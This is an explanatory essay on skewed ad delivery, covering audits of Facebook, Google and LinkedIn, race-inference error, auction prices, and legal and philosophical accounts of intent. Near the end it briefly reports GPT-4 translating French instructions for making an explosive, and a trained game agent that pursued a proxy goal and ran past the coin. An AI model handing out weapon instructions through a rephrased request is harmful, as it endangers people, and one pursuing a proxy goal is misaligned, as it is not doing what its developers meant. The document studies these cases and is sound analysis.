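Ali and colleagues varied the people in their job ads, but the results were inconclusive about whether this affected delivery. Kaplan, Gerzon and colleagues (2022) tested this directly in *Measurement and Analysis of Implied Identity in Ad Delivery Optimization*. They bought 100 stock photos of people, balanced by age, sex and race, and put each in an otherwise identical ad for a career guide. To count viewers by race, they used voters from Florida and North Carolina, with a reversed copy of every ad. Because they counted by whole states instead of smaller areas, less than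 1% of the ads reached people elsewhere. They chose states far apart so that few travelers from one would be counted in the other.

Ads picturing Black people reached an audience that was 73.8% Black, compared with 56.3% for ads picturing white people. Ads picturing children reached more women than other ads did (59.4%). Ads picturing women did not reach more women than ads picturing men did, partly because Facebook showed many of the ads picturing younger women to men over 55.

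Stock photos also differ in clothing, lighting and background, any of which might have affected delivery. So the team used an image generator to make artificial faces and altered one trait at a time, so that the same "person" appeared as Black or white, male or female, young or old. Ads with Black adult faces reached an audience that was 81% Black, while ads with white adult faces reached one that was 50% Black. Background and clothing are therefore unlikely to explain the racial result. Sex was less well isolated, because changing a face from male to female also tended to give it a broader smile.

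In May 2022, the team placed these faces on ads for the same 11 jobs that Ali and colleagues had used, and labeled them as employment ads, as Facebook's rules required. The audience for a lumber job ad was 55% Black when the ad pictured a Black man and 28% Black when it pictured a white man. Across all the jobs, a Black face raised the Black share of the audience by an average of about 10 percentage points. The sex of the face had no significant effect. This part of the study used 88 ads that each reached about 200 people, so the average is more reliable than the figure for any single job.

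The photo in a job ad affects delivery, but it is poor evidence of what the employer wanted. An employer might choose a photo of a white man only because it was the first in the catalog, and fewer Black users would then see the job. Another might choose a photo of a Black woman to attract more Black applicants, whom the rules forbid it to target. Kaplan and colleagues note that pictures could work this way.

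Pictures can also affect how the platform divides money between ads. Meta's budget optimization setting lets its system move spending toward the ads it predicts will perform best. *Race Discrimination in Internet Advertising* (2024), a field experiment, compared versions of a flower ad that showed lighter or darker skin. With the setting off, each of four versions received 25% of the money. With it on, one version with lighter skin received 66% and its counterpart with darker skin 15%, although almost the same share of viewers liked each (26.2% and 25.6%). This single comparison is only suggestive, because the four ads cost about $42 in total and a system that quickly shifts money to an early leader can turn a small chance difference into a large one.

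### When auditors have to guess race

Only a few American states publish voter records that list race. Elsewhere, auditors must infer it, usually with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), the surname-and-location method that Meta's correction system uses. *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2024) shows how this inference affects a paired-ad audit.

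They applied BISG to 100,000 North Carolina voters whose race they knew, and assigned a race whenever its probability exceeded 50%. Of the people the method classed as Black, 47% were white and 3% were from another group. Of those it classed as white, 14% were Black and 3% were from another group. An auditor who used these classifications to build a list that was half Black and half white would therefore target far more white people than Black people.

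Suppose an auditor targets 10,000 people, half of them labeled Black, and runs a job ad alongside a neutral ad. The platform shows the neutral ad to 6.5% of everyone, and the job ad to 5.2% of Black users and 7.8% of everyone else. The table shows what the auditor would expect to measure if every person's race were labeled correctly, and what the auditor would expect to measure given the error rates above.

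| | With true race | With inferred race |
|---|---|---|
| "Black" users who see the job ad | 260 | 325 |
| "White" users who see the job ad | 390 | 371 |
| Black share of the job ad's audience | 40.0% | 46.7% |
| Black share of the neutral ad's audience | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Measured skew | 10.0 points | 3.3 points |
| Z | 3.6 | 1.2 |

The skew is easy to detect with the true data, but with inferred race, Z falls below 1.64, the threshold Imana and colleagues use, and the auditor would report no significant skew. The platform treats Black and white users the same way in both cases, but about half the people on the list inferred to be Black are not Black, so the list's members see the job ad more often than a list of only Black users would.

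The paper proves that, under its assumptions, this kind of error always makes skew look smaller and does not create skew where there is none. Audits that use inferred race therefore probably understate the skew they find, and may miss some skew entirely. One remedy is a larger audience. With 30,000 people instead of 10,000, the example would give a Z of about 2.1. Another is to require a higher probability before assigning a race. Raising the cutoff from 50% to 70% reduces the share of white people on the "Black" list from 47% to 38%, but it excludes everyone whose race can't be inferred that confidently from their name and address.

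Imana and colleagues also propose a correction. The auditor measures the error rates on people whose race is known, uses them to estimate how many Black and white users saw each ad, and repeats the significance test. In simulations, the corrected test found skews that the ordinary test missed. They have not tried the correction on real ads, and it treats the error rates as exact. Since it enlarges chance differences along with real ones, ignoring uncertainty in the error rates could lead an auditor to report skew that isn't there.

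The method also assumes that there are two groups of interest and that the delivery system responds to people's true race. The second assumption is plausible because a model trained on a person's behavior does not depend on the race BISG infers from their surname.

### Newer evidence from Google and LinkedIn

The 2019 and 2022 figures for job and housing ads on Facebook do not describe how Meta delivers such ads today, because its correction system has covered housing ads since January 2023 and job and credit ads since later that year. The figures also come from only one company's platform and from American users, although the campaign group Global Witness has run similar job-ad tests in Europe.

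*Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026) provides more recent evidence from a second platform, Google Search. The researchers worked with a US state agency that advertised grants, tax information and other help for small businesses. Women owned fewer businesses than men in the state, and the agency wanted its ads to reach both equally so that the gap would not widen. Between April and November 2024, the ads consistently reached more users whom Google labeled male than female.

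This was a real campaign by an advertiser with a stated aim and a reason to pursue it, so it is closer to ordinary practice than the researchers' test ads. But it was not a paired-ad audit, and it can't separate the effect of Google's predictions from the effects of competition or of possibly more men searching for business advice. It also relies on Google's own labels of male, female and unknown, so a comparison of men and women leaves out the unknown group. Google often has less information about users than Facebook does, because many people search without logging in. According to Corpus and Koenecke, people with few online traces, who tend to be poorer, and people who are neither male nor female are more likely to be labeled unknown.

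Employers also use optimizers to find candidates directly. LinkedIn Talent Search gives recruiters a ranked list of people who match a query, scored on how well qualified they seem and how likely they are to reply. In 2019, LinkedIn reported that it adjusted these lists by sex, so that if women make up 40% of the matching candidates, they should make up about 40% of the first 25 results, the first 50 and so on.

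Behzad, Devic and colleagues (2026), in *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*, checked this from outside the company. Between December 2024 and May 2025, they ran 78 queries from New York and collected the rankings of about 26,000 candidates. They inferred sex from first names, and these labels matched their own reading of names and photos 95% of the time. Their labels for race, reduced to white and other, matched only 72% of the time, so the results for sex are more reliable.

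In nearly all the detailed queries, women were underrepresented among the first 25 results compared with their share of all the candidates found. The gap shrank further down and had mostly disappeared by rank 100. To compare this with LinkedIn's own figures, the team used the company's measure:

**skew at rank k = ln(group's share of the top k ÷ group's share of all candidates)**

If women are 40% of the candidates but only 8 of the first 25 (32%), the skew is ln(32/40), or −0.22. LinkedIn uses the figure for the worse-off sex in each list. It had reported that its adjustment improved the average over the first 100 results from −0.259 (77% of the expected share) to −0.011 (99%). Behzad and colleagues found significantly larger shortfalls at ranks 25, 50, 75 and 100 in the 12 queries for which they could see almost every candidate.

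Some shortfall is unavoidable near the top, since women can only make up none, a third, two thirds or all of the first three results. The team subtracted the best possible result at each rank, and women still fell short. Errors in guessing sex from names would also push the measure below zero, because it always records the worse-off group, but random errors would not explain why that group was so consistently women.

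The researchers also repeated queries over five days and found that women dropped out of the first 25 and first 50 results more often than men, by about 7 percentage points on average. The measure does not compare women and men who started at the same rank, so part of the difference could come from women starting lower within those results. The researchers could not tell whether candidates dropped out because someone had hired them or because LinkedIn had reordered the list.

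Finding the cause would require something like a paired-ad audit, with two invented candidates who differ only in sex, but LinkedIn's spam detection and identity checks blocked the team's attempts to create such profiles. So the shortfall at the top could reflect differences in candidates' qualifications, LinkedIn's predictions about who will reply, or a weakness in the adjustment.

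## Which differences count as discrimination: qualifications, prices and other causes

A skewed audience is not always evidence of discrimination. In the earlier example of forklift drivers, suppose 300 men and 100 women near the parcel company held a license. If the platform showed the ad to all 400 and nobody else, the audience would be 75% male. That is a skew of 25 percentage points compared with a local population that is half male, but no skew compared with the people who could do the job.

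A platform could defend many audit results by pointing to differences in qualifications. Ali and colleagues' lumber ad reached mostly men, but if most people with experience of lumber work were men, a system that looked for experience would have found a similar audience. American employers may generally select on qualifications but not on sex or race. So an auditor who finds a skew but can't rule out qualifications as its cause hasn't shown discrimination.

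### Similar jobs with different workforces

Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, tested this defense with pairs of jobs that had similar requirements but different workforces. Domino's and Instacart, for example, both hire food delivery drivers. About 98% of Domino's drivers were men, according to a British pay report, while more than half of Instacart's were women. Someone who can do one of these jobs can usually do the other, so a system that selected people only by their qualifications should show the two ads to similar audiences. A system that had learned who usually responds to each company might show them to different people.

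The comparison depends on three groups, each contained in the one before: the people the advertiser targets, those among them whom the platform considers qualified, and those among the qualified who are online while the ads run. Both ads have the same targeting, similar requirements and the same hours, so the last group should be the same for both. If the platform picks from that group without regard to sex, then

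**women's share of the first audience = women's share of the qualified people online = women's share of the second audience**

Only the platform knows the middle figure, but the auditor can compare the other two directly.

In February 2021, the team advertised three pairs of real job openings on Facebook and LinkedIn, running each pair three times with different lists of North Carolina voters. They used neutral wording and pictures of logos or offices, spent up to $50 on each ad, and asked the platforms to find people likely to apply or click.

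| Job | Employer with fewer women | Employer with more women | Runs with significant skew on Facebook | Runs with significant skew on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's (2% women) | Instacart (over 50%) | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Software engineer | Nvidia (19% of all staff) | Netflix (35% of technical staff) | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive (18% in car dealerships generally) | Reeds Jewelers (62% in jewelry stores generally) | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

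In all nine Facebook runs, the employer with more women reached a larger share of women. Differences in qualifications are unlikely to explain that.

The one significant result on LinkedIn went in the opposite direction from the workforces. Its Z was 2.15, just above the threshold of 1.96, whereas Z for the same jobs on Facebook was at least 11. Nine independent tests at this threshold have about a 37% chance of at least one false positive, so the LinkedIn result may well be due to chance.

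The other LinkedIn results don't rule out a small skew. In one run of the driver ads, the published counts show an audience that was 54% female for Instacart and 49% for Domino's, a gap in the expected direction. With about 450 identifiable viewers per ad, a gap had to exceed about 6.5 points to be statistically significant. LinkedIn didn't report viewers' sex, so the team inferred it from the viewers' counties and could not classify 31% to 44% of viewers in the runs for which it gave figures.

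The design controls for qualifications better than for interest. Women may have been more likely to click on Instacart's ad, perhaps because more of them shopped there, and Facebook may have predicted this accurately. Imana and colleagues argue that such a prediction is not a qualification, even if it brings more clicks. A defender of the platform could reply that people benefit from seeing jobs they are likely to want. But the prediction for each woman depends partly on how other women have behaved, so a woman who would gladly deliver pizzas may not see the Domino's ad.

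The team also repeated the Facebook runs with reach as the goal. The gaps were generally smaller, but seven of the nine runs still showed significant skew. When an advertiser asks for applicants, the platform can argue that it is only carrying out that request. The argument is much weaker when the advertiser asks only to reach as many people as possible.

### College ads and race

To test for racial discrimination in the same way, an auditor needs two similar opportunities that attract different racial groups. *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2024) uses for-profit and public colleges in the United States. In 2022, 25% of students at for-profit colleges were Black, compared with 14% at public ones. For-profit colleges have often aimed their recruitment at racial minorities, so a model trained on past behavior could have learned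 to associate these colleges with Black users.

Education ads may also harm the people who see them, whereas the usual concern is about people who miss an ad. Students at for-profit colleges tend to earn less and default on more loans than comparable students elsewhere, so a group that sees more ads for these colleges may be worse off than a group that sees fewer. Meta's correction system does not cover education ads.

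The team chose colleges that admitted roughly half or more of their applicants and offered part-time degrees online, which limited the influence of grades and distance. One pair was Strayer University, where 79% of students were Black, and Colorado State University, where 7% were. Both admitted nearly all applicants. The ads ran between April 2023 and April 2024 and targeted equal numbers of Black and white voters in North Carolina, with a reversed list for each test.

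With neutral pictures of campuses or logos, the for-profit college's ad reached a larger share of Black users in all six tests, and the difference was significant in five. The team then used ads the colleges had run themselves. The for-profit colleges' ads more often showed Black faces and the public colleges' ads white ones, so the team picked ads that followed this pattern. In one comparison of Strayer and Colorado State, the gap was 7 points with neutral ads and 11 points with real ones. The neutral ads are better evidence about the platform alone, because the larger gap also reflects the colleges' choice of pictures.

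Three more tests used private universities that had faced legal scrutiny over their marketing or recruitment. The audience for DeVry University's ad was 52% Black, compared with 44% for Colorado State's. All three gaps were in the same direction, and two were significant. These ads also used the colleges' own pictures.

The colleges in each pair differ in more than their students' race. Black users may have been more familiar with Strayer, or more likely to know someone who studied there, and either could make them more interested in its ad. The team reduced this problem by avoiding elite colleges and targeting people in a state not tied to the colleges' locations, but could not eliminate it. They still call the result discrimination, because they judge it by its outcome and expect the platform to justify the cause. An auditor who used the word only for differences that users' real interests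 could not explain would need more evidence.

### When one group costs more to reach

Both ads in a pair face the same rival bids, so a paired-ad audit cancels out the effect of prices. Prices still affect who sees an ordinary ad, and they may have been the main cause of the skew in the campaign that Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) studied in *Algorithmic Bias?*.

The researchers worked with a small website about careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). They ran the same Facebook ad, "Information about STEM careers", in 191 countries and targeted all adults. The website initially offered up to 20 cents a click and raised its offer in 29 countries where the ad was reaching too few people.

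The ad appeared about 2.5 million times on men's screens and 2.0 million times on women's. Men received 15% more impressions than women among people aged 18 to 24, and 45% more among those aged 35 to 44.

Lambrecht and Tucker considered several explanations:

- **Women might click less.** In fact they clicked more, on 0.167% of impressions compared with 0.131% for men.
- **Women might use Facebook less.** Facebook's figures suggested that women were the more active users.
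- **The system might have learned local prejudices.** The gap in how many people saw the ad was no larger in countries where women had less education or took less part in the labor market.
- **Women might cost more to reach.** Facebook advised advertisers to bid about 5 cents more for women, when the average suggested bid was 45 cents. The difference was concentrated among women aged 25 to 44.

The click rates are weaker evidence than they look, because they cover only people who saw the ad. If ad slots for women cost more, the ad would win one mainly when the platform predicted that the woman was unusually likely to click. Women who didn't see the ad may have been less interested.

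The website paid almost exactly the same per click for both sexes, about 12 cents. This is consistent with the explanation based on price, because an advertiser pays only for auctions it wins. Suppose the cost of reaching men is spread evenly between 10 and 30 cents a click, and the cost of reaching women between 10 and 40 cents. An advertiser that offers at most 20 cents wins half of the men's auctions and a third of the women's. It pays an average of 15 cents a click for both sexes, but 60% of its audience is male if men and women have equal numbers of ad slots.

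Other advertisers may bid more for women because women are better customers. At an online retailer whose records the researchers examined, women who clicked on an ad were more likely than men to put something in their shopping cart. Such a retailer can keep a STEM ad off women's screens by competing for the same slots, even if nobody there has any view about women in engineering.

The economist Gary Becker argued that competition tends to limit discrimination in hiring, because firms that don't discriminate can hire the excluded workers more cheaply. Lambrecht and Tucker point out that advertisers have the opposite incentive. Women cost more to reach, so an advertiser trying to save money reaches fewer of them.

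The researchers tried to correct the imbalance by running separate ads for men and women, which would have let them pay more to reach women. Facebook rejected the ads because its rules, meant to stop employers from leaving women out, barred job advertisers from excluding either sex.

Similar ads on Google's display network, Instagram and Twitter also reached more men. Instagram showed the ad 9,595 times to men and 1,560 times to women. Clicks from women cost more there, but women also clicked less than half as often, so predicted interest may have contributed to the gap. The researchers never saw rivals' bids, and they call their evidence on price "suggestive rather than conclusive". Ali and colleagues later found that larger budgets reached more women, which fits the price explanation.

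### When the system learns about one group more slowly

Skew can arise even when two groups click equally often and cost about the same to reach. Latanya Sweeney reported in 2013 that Google searches for names common among Black Americans were more likely to bring up ads suggesting the person had an arrest record. In *Apparent algorithmic discrimination and real-time algorithmic learning in digital search advertising*, Lambrecht and Tucker (2024) looked for a cause other than prejudice among advertisers or users.

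In 2019, the researchers set up 865 Google ad campaigns. Each targeted searches for one full name, like those a recruiter might make when checking an applicant. About half the first names were typical of Black Americans and half of white Americans. Every campaign used the same ad for government jobs and the same maximum bid.

| After six weeks | Black names | White names |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigns whose ad Google was still willing to show | 22% | 11% |
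| Average click rate | 0.53% | 0.56% |
| Average impressions per campaign | 13 | 88 |
| Campaigns with a quality score | 74% | 95% |

Few people clicked on the ad, and once Google had enough data to score its quality, the score was always low. Google had enough data sooner for white names because people searched for them more often. The ad therefore lasted longer beside Black names, although searchers liked it no better there. Among names with similar numbers of searches, race made no significant difference. Prices explained only a small part of the gap.

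Some of the Black-name campaigns counted as eligible had never shown an ad. Excluding all campaigns with no impressions narrows the difference to 19% against 11%. The study also concerns the race associated with the searched name, and the researchers did not know the race of the people searching.

Lambrecht and Tucker explain why group size matters with an example of 300 Black people and 3,000 white people. If the system has to show a bad ad to 100 people in each group before dropping it, a Black person's chance of seeing the ad is 33%, and a white person's is about 3%.

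The effect reverses when the ad is useful. In a second test, the researchers advertised government information about job discrimination beside searches such as "discrimination Muslim". Within a day, Google had made the ad ineligible for searches about discrimination against Jews and Muslims, after 18 and 20 impressions. It remained eligible for searches about Hindus, Protestants and several other groups, where it had appeared at most twice. So people searching about Jews and Muslims lost a useful ad sooner than people searching about groups for whom Google had less data. The ad also remained eligible for the broader search "discrimination Christian" after 25 impressions, but two had led to clicks, a higher rate than for the searches about Jews or Muslims. The test was short and small, but it suggests that whether slower learning harms a group depends on the ad.

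### Finding a difference without finding who caused it

In the paired-ad audits, the researchers placed the ads themselves, so they knew that the advertiser had not asked for an audience of one sex. In *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings*, Datta, Tschantz and Datta (2014) instead simulated the people who see Google's ads. They set the gender to female in half of 1,000 automated browsers and to male in the other half, sent them all to the same popular job sites, and then recorded the ads that Google placed on the *Times of India* website.

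Ads for a career coaching service that promised jobs paying "$200k+" appeared 1,852 times for the male group and 318 times for the female group. The researchers assigned the gender setting at random and the browsers otherwise behaved alike, so the setting caused the gap, and differences in men's and women's behavior during the experiment can't explain it.

The experiment could not show what caused the difference. The coaching service may have targeted men, which Google's policies allowed. Google's system may have predicted that men were more likely to click, or other advertisers may have outbid the service for ad space shown to women. MediaPost, an advertising trade publication, quoted a Google spokesperson as saying that advertisers "can choose to target the audience they want to reach", but that doesn't establish what this advertiser chose.

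Datta and colleagues would assign blame according to what caused the outcome. If Google had made it easy for the advertiser to discriminate, they would blame both. If the advertiser had evaded Google's safeguards by targeting traits that correlate with gender, they would blame only the advertiser. If Google had decided by itself to show the ad to men, they would blame only Google. They accept that nobody may be at fault, but they would still consider the outcome unjust.

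A follow-up paper, *Discrimination in Online Advertising* (Datta, Datta and colleagues, 2018), examined how several parties might contribute to such an outcome. According to a passage quoted in lecture slides from Data Responsibly, an advertiser "with discriminatory intentions" could use Google's system to show job ads unequally to men and women. Deliberate targeting could therefore explain the coaching ads, but the passage doesn't establish that it was the actual cause.

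The finding is also narrow. The team's four other gender experiments were inconclusive. When they repeated this one two months later, the coaching ads appeared only to the male group and only 48 times, which was too few for a significant result.

### Causes of skew and the tests that separate them

The table lists price and rival bidding separately, although both are part of the same auction. Rivals' bids determine what a slot costs, and the advertiser's own bid and budget determine which slots it can afford.

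| Cause | How it skews an audience | Test that helps isolate it | Does it require a person with a discriminatory aim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeting | The advertiser selects mostly men | Check the ad order, or run the same ad with an audience open to everyone | No. Someone chooses the audience, but the reason may be commercial |
| Price | A low bid or small budget buys mostly men's slots | Run the same ad with several bids or budgets | No |
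| Rival bidders | Other advertisers pay more to reach women | Compare auction prices for men and women; paired ads cancel this effect | No. Rivals may only want customers |
| Predicted response | The platform expects men to respond more to this ad | Run paired ads for jobs with similar requirements | No |
| User behavior | More men are online, or men click more | Use simulated users who behave alike; paired ads cancel differences in time online | No |
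| Speed of learning | The system takes longer to judge an ad for a smaller group | Compare groups with similar amounts of data | No |

None of these causes requires a discriminatory aim, but someone with such an aim could exploit several of them. An employer who wanted few women to apply, and knew that women cost more to reach, could set a low bid. The audience would look the same as if the employer couldn't afford to bid more.

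## Intent: what an operator, a company or an optimizer can be said to intend

Most people would judge an employer that bids low on ads to keep women away more harshly than one that bids low to save money, even if the ads reach the same audience. They differ in intent, but "intent" can mean several states of mind, and some fit advertisers, platforms and software better than others.

### Purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence

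The American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code*, which many American states have partly adopted, distinguishes four grades of fault. The table applies each grade to a manager at the parcel company whose low bid keeps the warehouse ad off most women's screens.

| Grade | The person... | The manager... |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | has the result as a conscious object | bids low so that fewer women will see the ad |
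| Knowledge | is practically certain that the result will follow | bids low to save money, after seeing every earlier ad at that price reach mostly men |
| Recklessness | consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk | has read that cheap ads often miss women, and doesn't check |
| Negligence | should be aware of such a risk, but isn't | has never wondered who sees the ads, though a careful employer would |

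Discrimination law doesn't use this scale, but the scale helps to show what people disagree about when they argue over "intent". The Code defines "with intent" as purpose only. Tort law, which covers private lawsuits over injuries, defines intent more broadly. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) cites a standard summary of tort law, according to which courts treat people who act knowing that a result is substantially certain as if they had wanted it. The manager who knows from experience that the ad will miss women therefore intends that result in the tort sense but not in the Code's.

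Intent also differs from motive, which is the reason someone has an aim. One manager might want only male drivers because he dislikes women, and another because he thinks customers prefer men. Their motives differ, but both intend to exclude women. A company's sincere goodwill toward women is therefore better evidence of its motives than of its intent.

### "Because of" and "in spite of"

The Supreme Court distinguished purpose from knowledge in *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979). Massachusetts law ranked any veteran with a passing score on a civil service examination above all nonveterans. Helen Feeney, a nonveteran, had the second-highest score on a 1971 examination for a job with the Board of Dental Examiners. The law moved her to sixth, behind five male veterans, and a lower-scoring veteran got the job. Over 98% of the state's veterans were men, and the preference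 applied to about 60% of the state's public jobs.

A lower court struck the law down, finding its effect on women "too inevitable to have been 'unintended'". The Supreme Court reversed. It agreed that the legislature could foresee the effect, but held that a discriminatory purpose requires more than awareness of consequences. The legislature must have "selected or reaffirmed" the policy at least partly "because of" its adverse effects on women, not merely "in spite of" them. The Court said that an inevitable effect can support an inference of purpose, but that such an inference is not proof. It added that most laws affect some groups unevenly, and that weighing those effects is a job for legislatures.

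Before considering the law's purpose, the Court asked whether the law classified people by sex, openly or covertly. It found that the law did not, because many men were not veterans either, and the law disadvantaged them in the same way as Feeney.

*Feeney* interprets the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, which binds governments, not Facebook or the parcel company. Statutes on jobs and housing have their own tests. But the distinction between "because of" and "in spite of" applies to anyone who keeps a policy knowing that it has uneven effects.

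### Four cases

Suppose the parcel company's manager places the ad, hires from the applicants and never opens the audience breakdown. The manager has neither the purpose of discriminating nor knowledge that the ad's delivery was skewed, and someone who has never heard of skewed delivery cannot consciously disregard the risk of it. That leaves negligence, which depends on what the manager should have known.

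Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, discuss a similar case, in which a doctor honestly believes a drug is safe but was too lazy to read a warning about patients with heart conditions, and one of them dies. They would judge the doctor by the risk he would have seen had he read the warning. The comparison works for a large recruiter that buys thousands of ads and could look at the breakdowns. It is weaker for a small employer, which has little reason to read computer science papers about ad delivery. A manager who avoided the breakdown because he suspected what it would show would be in a worse position, since American courts often treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

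Suppose a platform's managers know from audits that ad delivery can be skewed, and they go on ranking ads by predicted clicks. If they deliver 10,000 ads for warehouse jobs a year, they can be practically certain that many will reach mostly men, but not that any particular ad will. They therefore know about the pattern, but are at most reckless about each ad.

Under *Feeney*, managers who keep the objective after an audit are probably still acting "in spite of" its effect on women. The word "reaffirmed" means that the decision to keep the objective counts as much as the decision to adopt it, but keeping it shows intent only if the managers did so because of that effect. If they would be equally happy with a balanced audience that clicked as often, they did not keep it for that reason. Meta comes close to this case only for ads that its correction system leaves out, such as education ads.

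A company also has no single mind. It may be that a research team has read the audits, a product team sets the objective, and an executive who knows about neither approves the budget. Ayres and Balkin point out that the law has long had this problem with partnerships and corporations, and often handles it by ascribing an intention to the organization instead of searching for one.

Two engineers might each delete sex from the model's inputs, knowing that proxies for it remain. One hopes to reduce the skew. The other wants the company to be able to say it never uses sex, but expects the skew and the clicks it brings to continue. They write the same code and know the same facts, so only their purposes differ.

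An engineer's knowledge that proxies remain is weak evidence of fault by itself, because no engineer could remove them all. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, an article in the *California Law Review*, notes that a programmer who tries to strip out race and every proxy for it must first decide what counts as a proxy, and that the answer is "far from obvious". The engineer's next steps are better evidence. An engineer who deletes the trait and then measures the remaining skew is managing a known risk, while one who refuses to measure anything looks reckless, especially if a method such as Pope and Sydnor's would have removed part of the effect with little downside.

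**A model with an internal representation of sex.** Meta's large model condenses each person's history into a list of numbers. Suppose engineers find a pattern in those numbers that separates men from women, although nobody gave the model data on sex. They change only that pattern in Maria's numbers, setting it to the value typical of men. Her estimated chance of clicking the job ad rises from 1.2% to 1.9%, enough for the ad to win her slot.

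The experiment shows that the pattern affects the ranking. Finding the pattern alone would not show this, because a model can contain information it never uses. The engineers would also need to check that the pattern tracks sex rather than, say, an interest in physical work, which is more common among men.

If the result holds up, the question about purpose in *Feeney* may not arise. When a model infers people's sex and ranks them by it, that looks like covert classification by sex, whatever anyone intended. But a simpler model with only the truck flag could choose the same audience without representing sex. A rule that depended on internal representations would treat the two models differently, even though the same women would miss the ad.

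### Testing an optimizer for intention

Some computer scientists have tried to define intention precisely enough to apply it to machines. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner start from the idea that an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action not affected that outcome.

What someone intends by a choice depends on the alternative it is compared with. In one example, a man can take either of two jobs that each pay $1,000. One would impress his girlfriend and the other would please his parents, and he takes the first. If the alternative is not working, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her, but if the alternative is the other job, he intends only to impress her, because he would have earned the money anyway.

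In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) build on this definition. An agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing the same outcome under another action would make that action just as good for the agent. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would leave the garage alone if he were certain to get the money anyway, so he intends to get the money. He knows the fire will destroy the car but does not intend to destroy it, because he would still start the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway.

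Ward and colleagues also fix a flaw in the earlier definition, which could count an agent as intending something it had no power over. They prove that an agent can intend an outcome, in their sense, only if there is a causal chain of the form

**decision → outcome → score**

Destroying the car fails this test, because it does nothing for Bob.

The earlier truck flag example shows how the definition works. Showing the ad to flag holders gives an audience that is 80% male, while showing it to people picked at random gives a balanced one. To find out whether the optimizer intends the sex balance, suppose that showing the ad to people picked at random also guaranteed an audience that is 80% male, with everything else about that option unchanged.

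| What drives clicks | Clicks from flag holders | Clicks from a random audience | Clicks from a random audience made 80% male | Does the optimizer intend the sex balance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 13 | 10 | 13 | Yes |
| Both sex and interest in trucks | 13 | 10 | 11.5 | Yes, as part of its reason |
| Interest in trucks | 13 | 10 | 10 | No |

If sex drives clicks, the optimizer has no reason to prefer flag holders once the sex balance is fixed. A mostly male audience is then its means of getting clicks, as burning the garage is Bob's means of getting the money. If interest in trucks drives clicks, the optimizer would choose the same people anyway, and the male audience is a side effect, like Alice's car. In the mixed case, fixing the sex balance recovers only half of the extra clicks, so the male audience is one of two reasons for the choice. The definition allows for this because people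 often act for several reasons, none of which would be enough alone.

The answer therefore depends on the fact that decides whether the flag is a proxy for sex. This result is appealing but needs two qualifications.

On this definition, intention depends on what the agent believes. Ward and colleagues use a standard example from philosophy, in which Louis sets out to murder his uncle, loses control of his car on the way and kills a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. Louis did not intend to kill him that way, because he didn't know who the pedestrian was. An optimizer that has only the truck flag is in a similar position. Its model contains nothing that corresponds to sex, so at most it intends an audience of people who watch truck videos. The optimizer whose model has an internal representation of sex comes closer to intending a male audience.

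The other qualification concerns how to test for intention from outside. Ward and colleagues suggest guaranteeing an outcome and seeing whether the agent's behavior changes. They apply this to an AI agent trained on a video game in which the coin was always at the far end of the level. When researchers put the coin right in front of the agent, it ran past the coin to the end, so it had not been aiming for the coin. An optimizer with fixed weights would likewise go on choosing flag holders even if the sex balance no longer depended on its choice. One that kept learning from new clicks would lose its preference, because the flag would no longer predict them. By this test, the optimizer that keeps learning would have an intention and the one with fixed weights would not, although both had chosen the same audience for the same campaign.

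The test can also give odd results. GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 translated the instructions to teach the user. A more likely explanation is that the extra sentence made the request look dangerous.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner keep blame separate from intention. Their degree of blame for a bad outcome is

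**increase in the outcome's probability × (N − extra cost of the alternative) ÷ N**

where N sets how far cost counts as an excuse, and a larger N makes it count for less. Suppose that keeping the click objective gives a 90% chance of a skewed audience, and that correcting delivery would cut this to 30% at an extra cost of 2, with N set at 10. The platform's degree of blame is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. If no alternative would have reduced the skew, it is zero. Nothing in the calculation depends on whether the platform wanted the skew.

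### "Nobody aimed at the difference, so nobody discriminated"

A defender of the parcel company and Meta could argue as follows:

1. Neither the company nor Meta aimed to show the ad to fewer women.
2. An optimizer has no aims.
3. To discriminate is to treat someone worse because of a protected attribute, which requires an actor who takes that attribute as a reason.
4. So nobody discriminated.

The first premise is well supported. The company's ad invited applicants of any sex, and Meta ranks every ad with the same formula. But the premise is a factual claim, and a low bid or a deleted input can hide an intent to discriminate. The premise also becomes harder to defend over time. A platform that did not foresee the skew in 2015 could not claim ignorance after the audits. Knowing about the skew is not the same as intending it, but it gives people a reason to ask why nothing changed.

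The second premise fits most people's view of software. In the draft *Why the Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, the legal philosopher Hellman (2025) says that a machine-learning system that finds proxies doesn't want to discriminate and "is not motivated at all". It has a task and finds whatever predicts the result. Ward and colleagues' definition counts against the premise because it allows an optimizer to intend a sex balance as a means to clicks. A defender of the premise could reply that the definition is too broad, since its behavioral version could ascribe an intention to almost any system that adapts to changes, and few people would blame such a system for anything. That reply seems right about blame, but it doesn't show that the optimizer's choice had nothing to do with sex.

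Most of the dispute is about the third premise. Hellman adopts the philosopher Lily Hu's distinction between two readings of "because". The reasons view holds that people discriminate only if they treat the trait as a reason, while the causes view requires only that the trait caused the treatment. In Hellman's example, Jack sincerely rejects race as a factor in hiring but unconsciously sees a Black candidate as less qualified, and hires a white candidate. Jack discriminates by race on the causes view but not on the reasons view.

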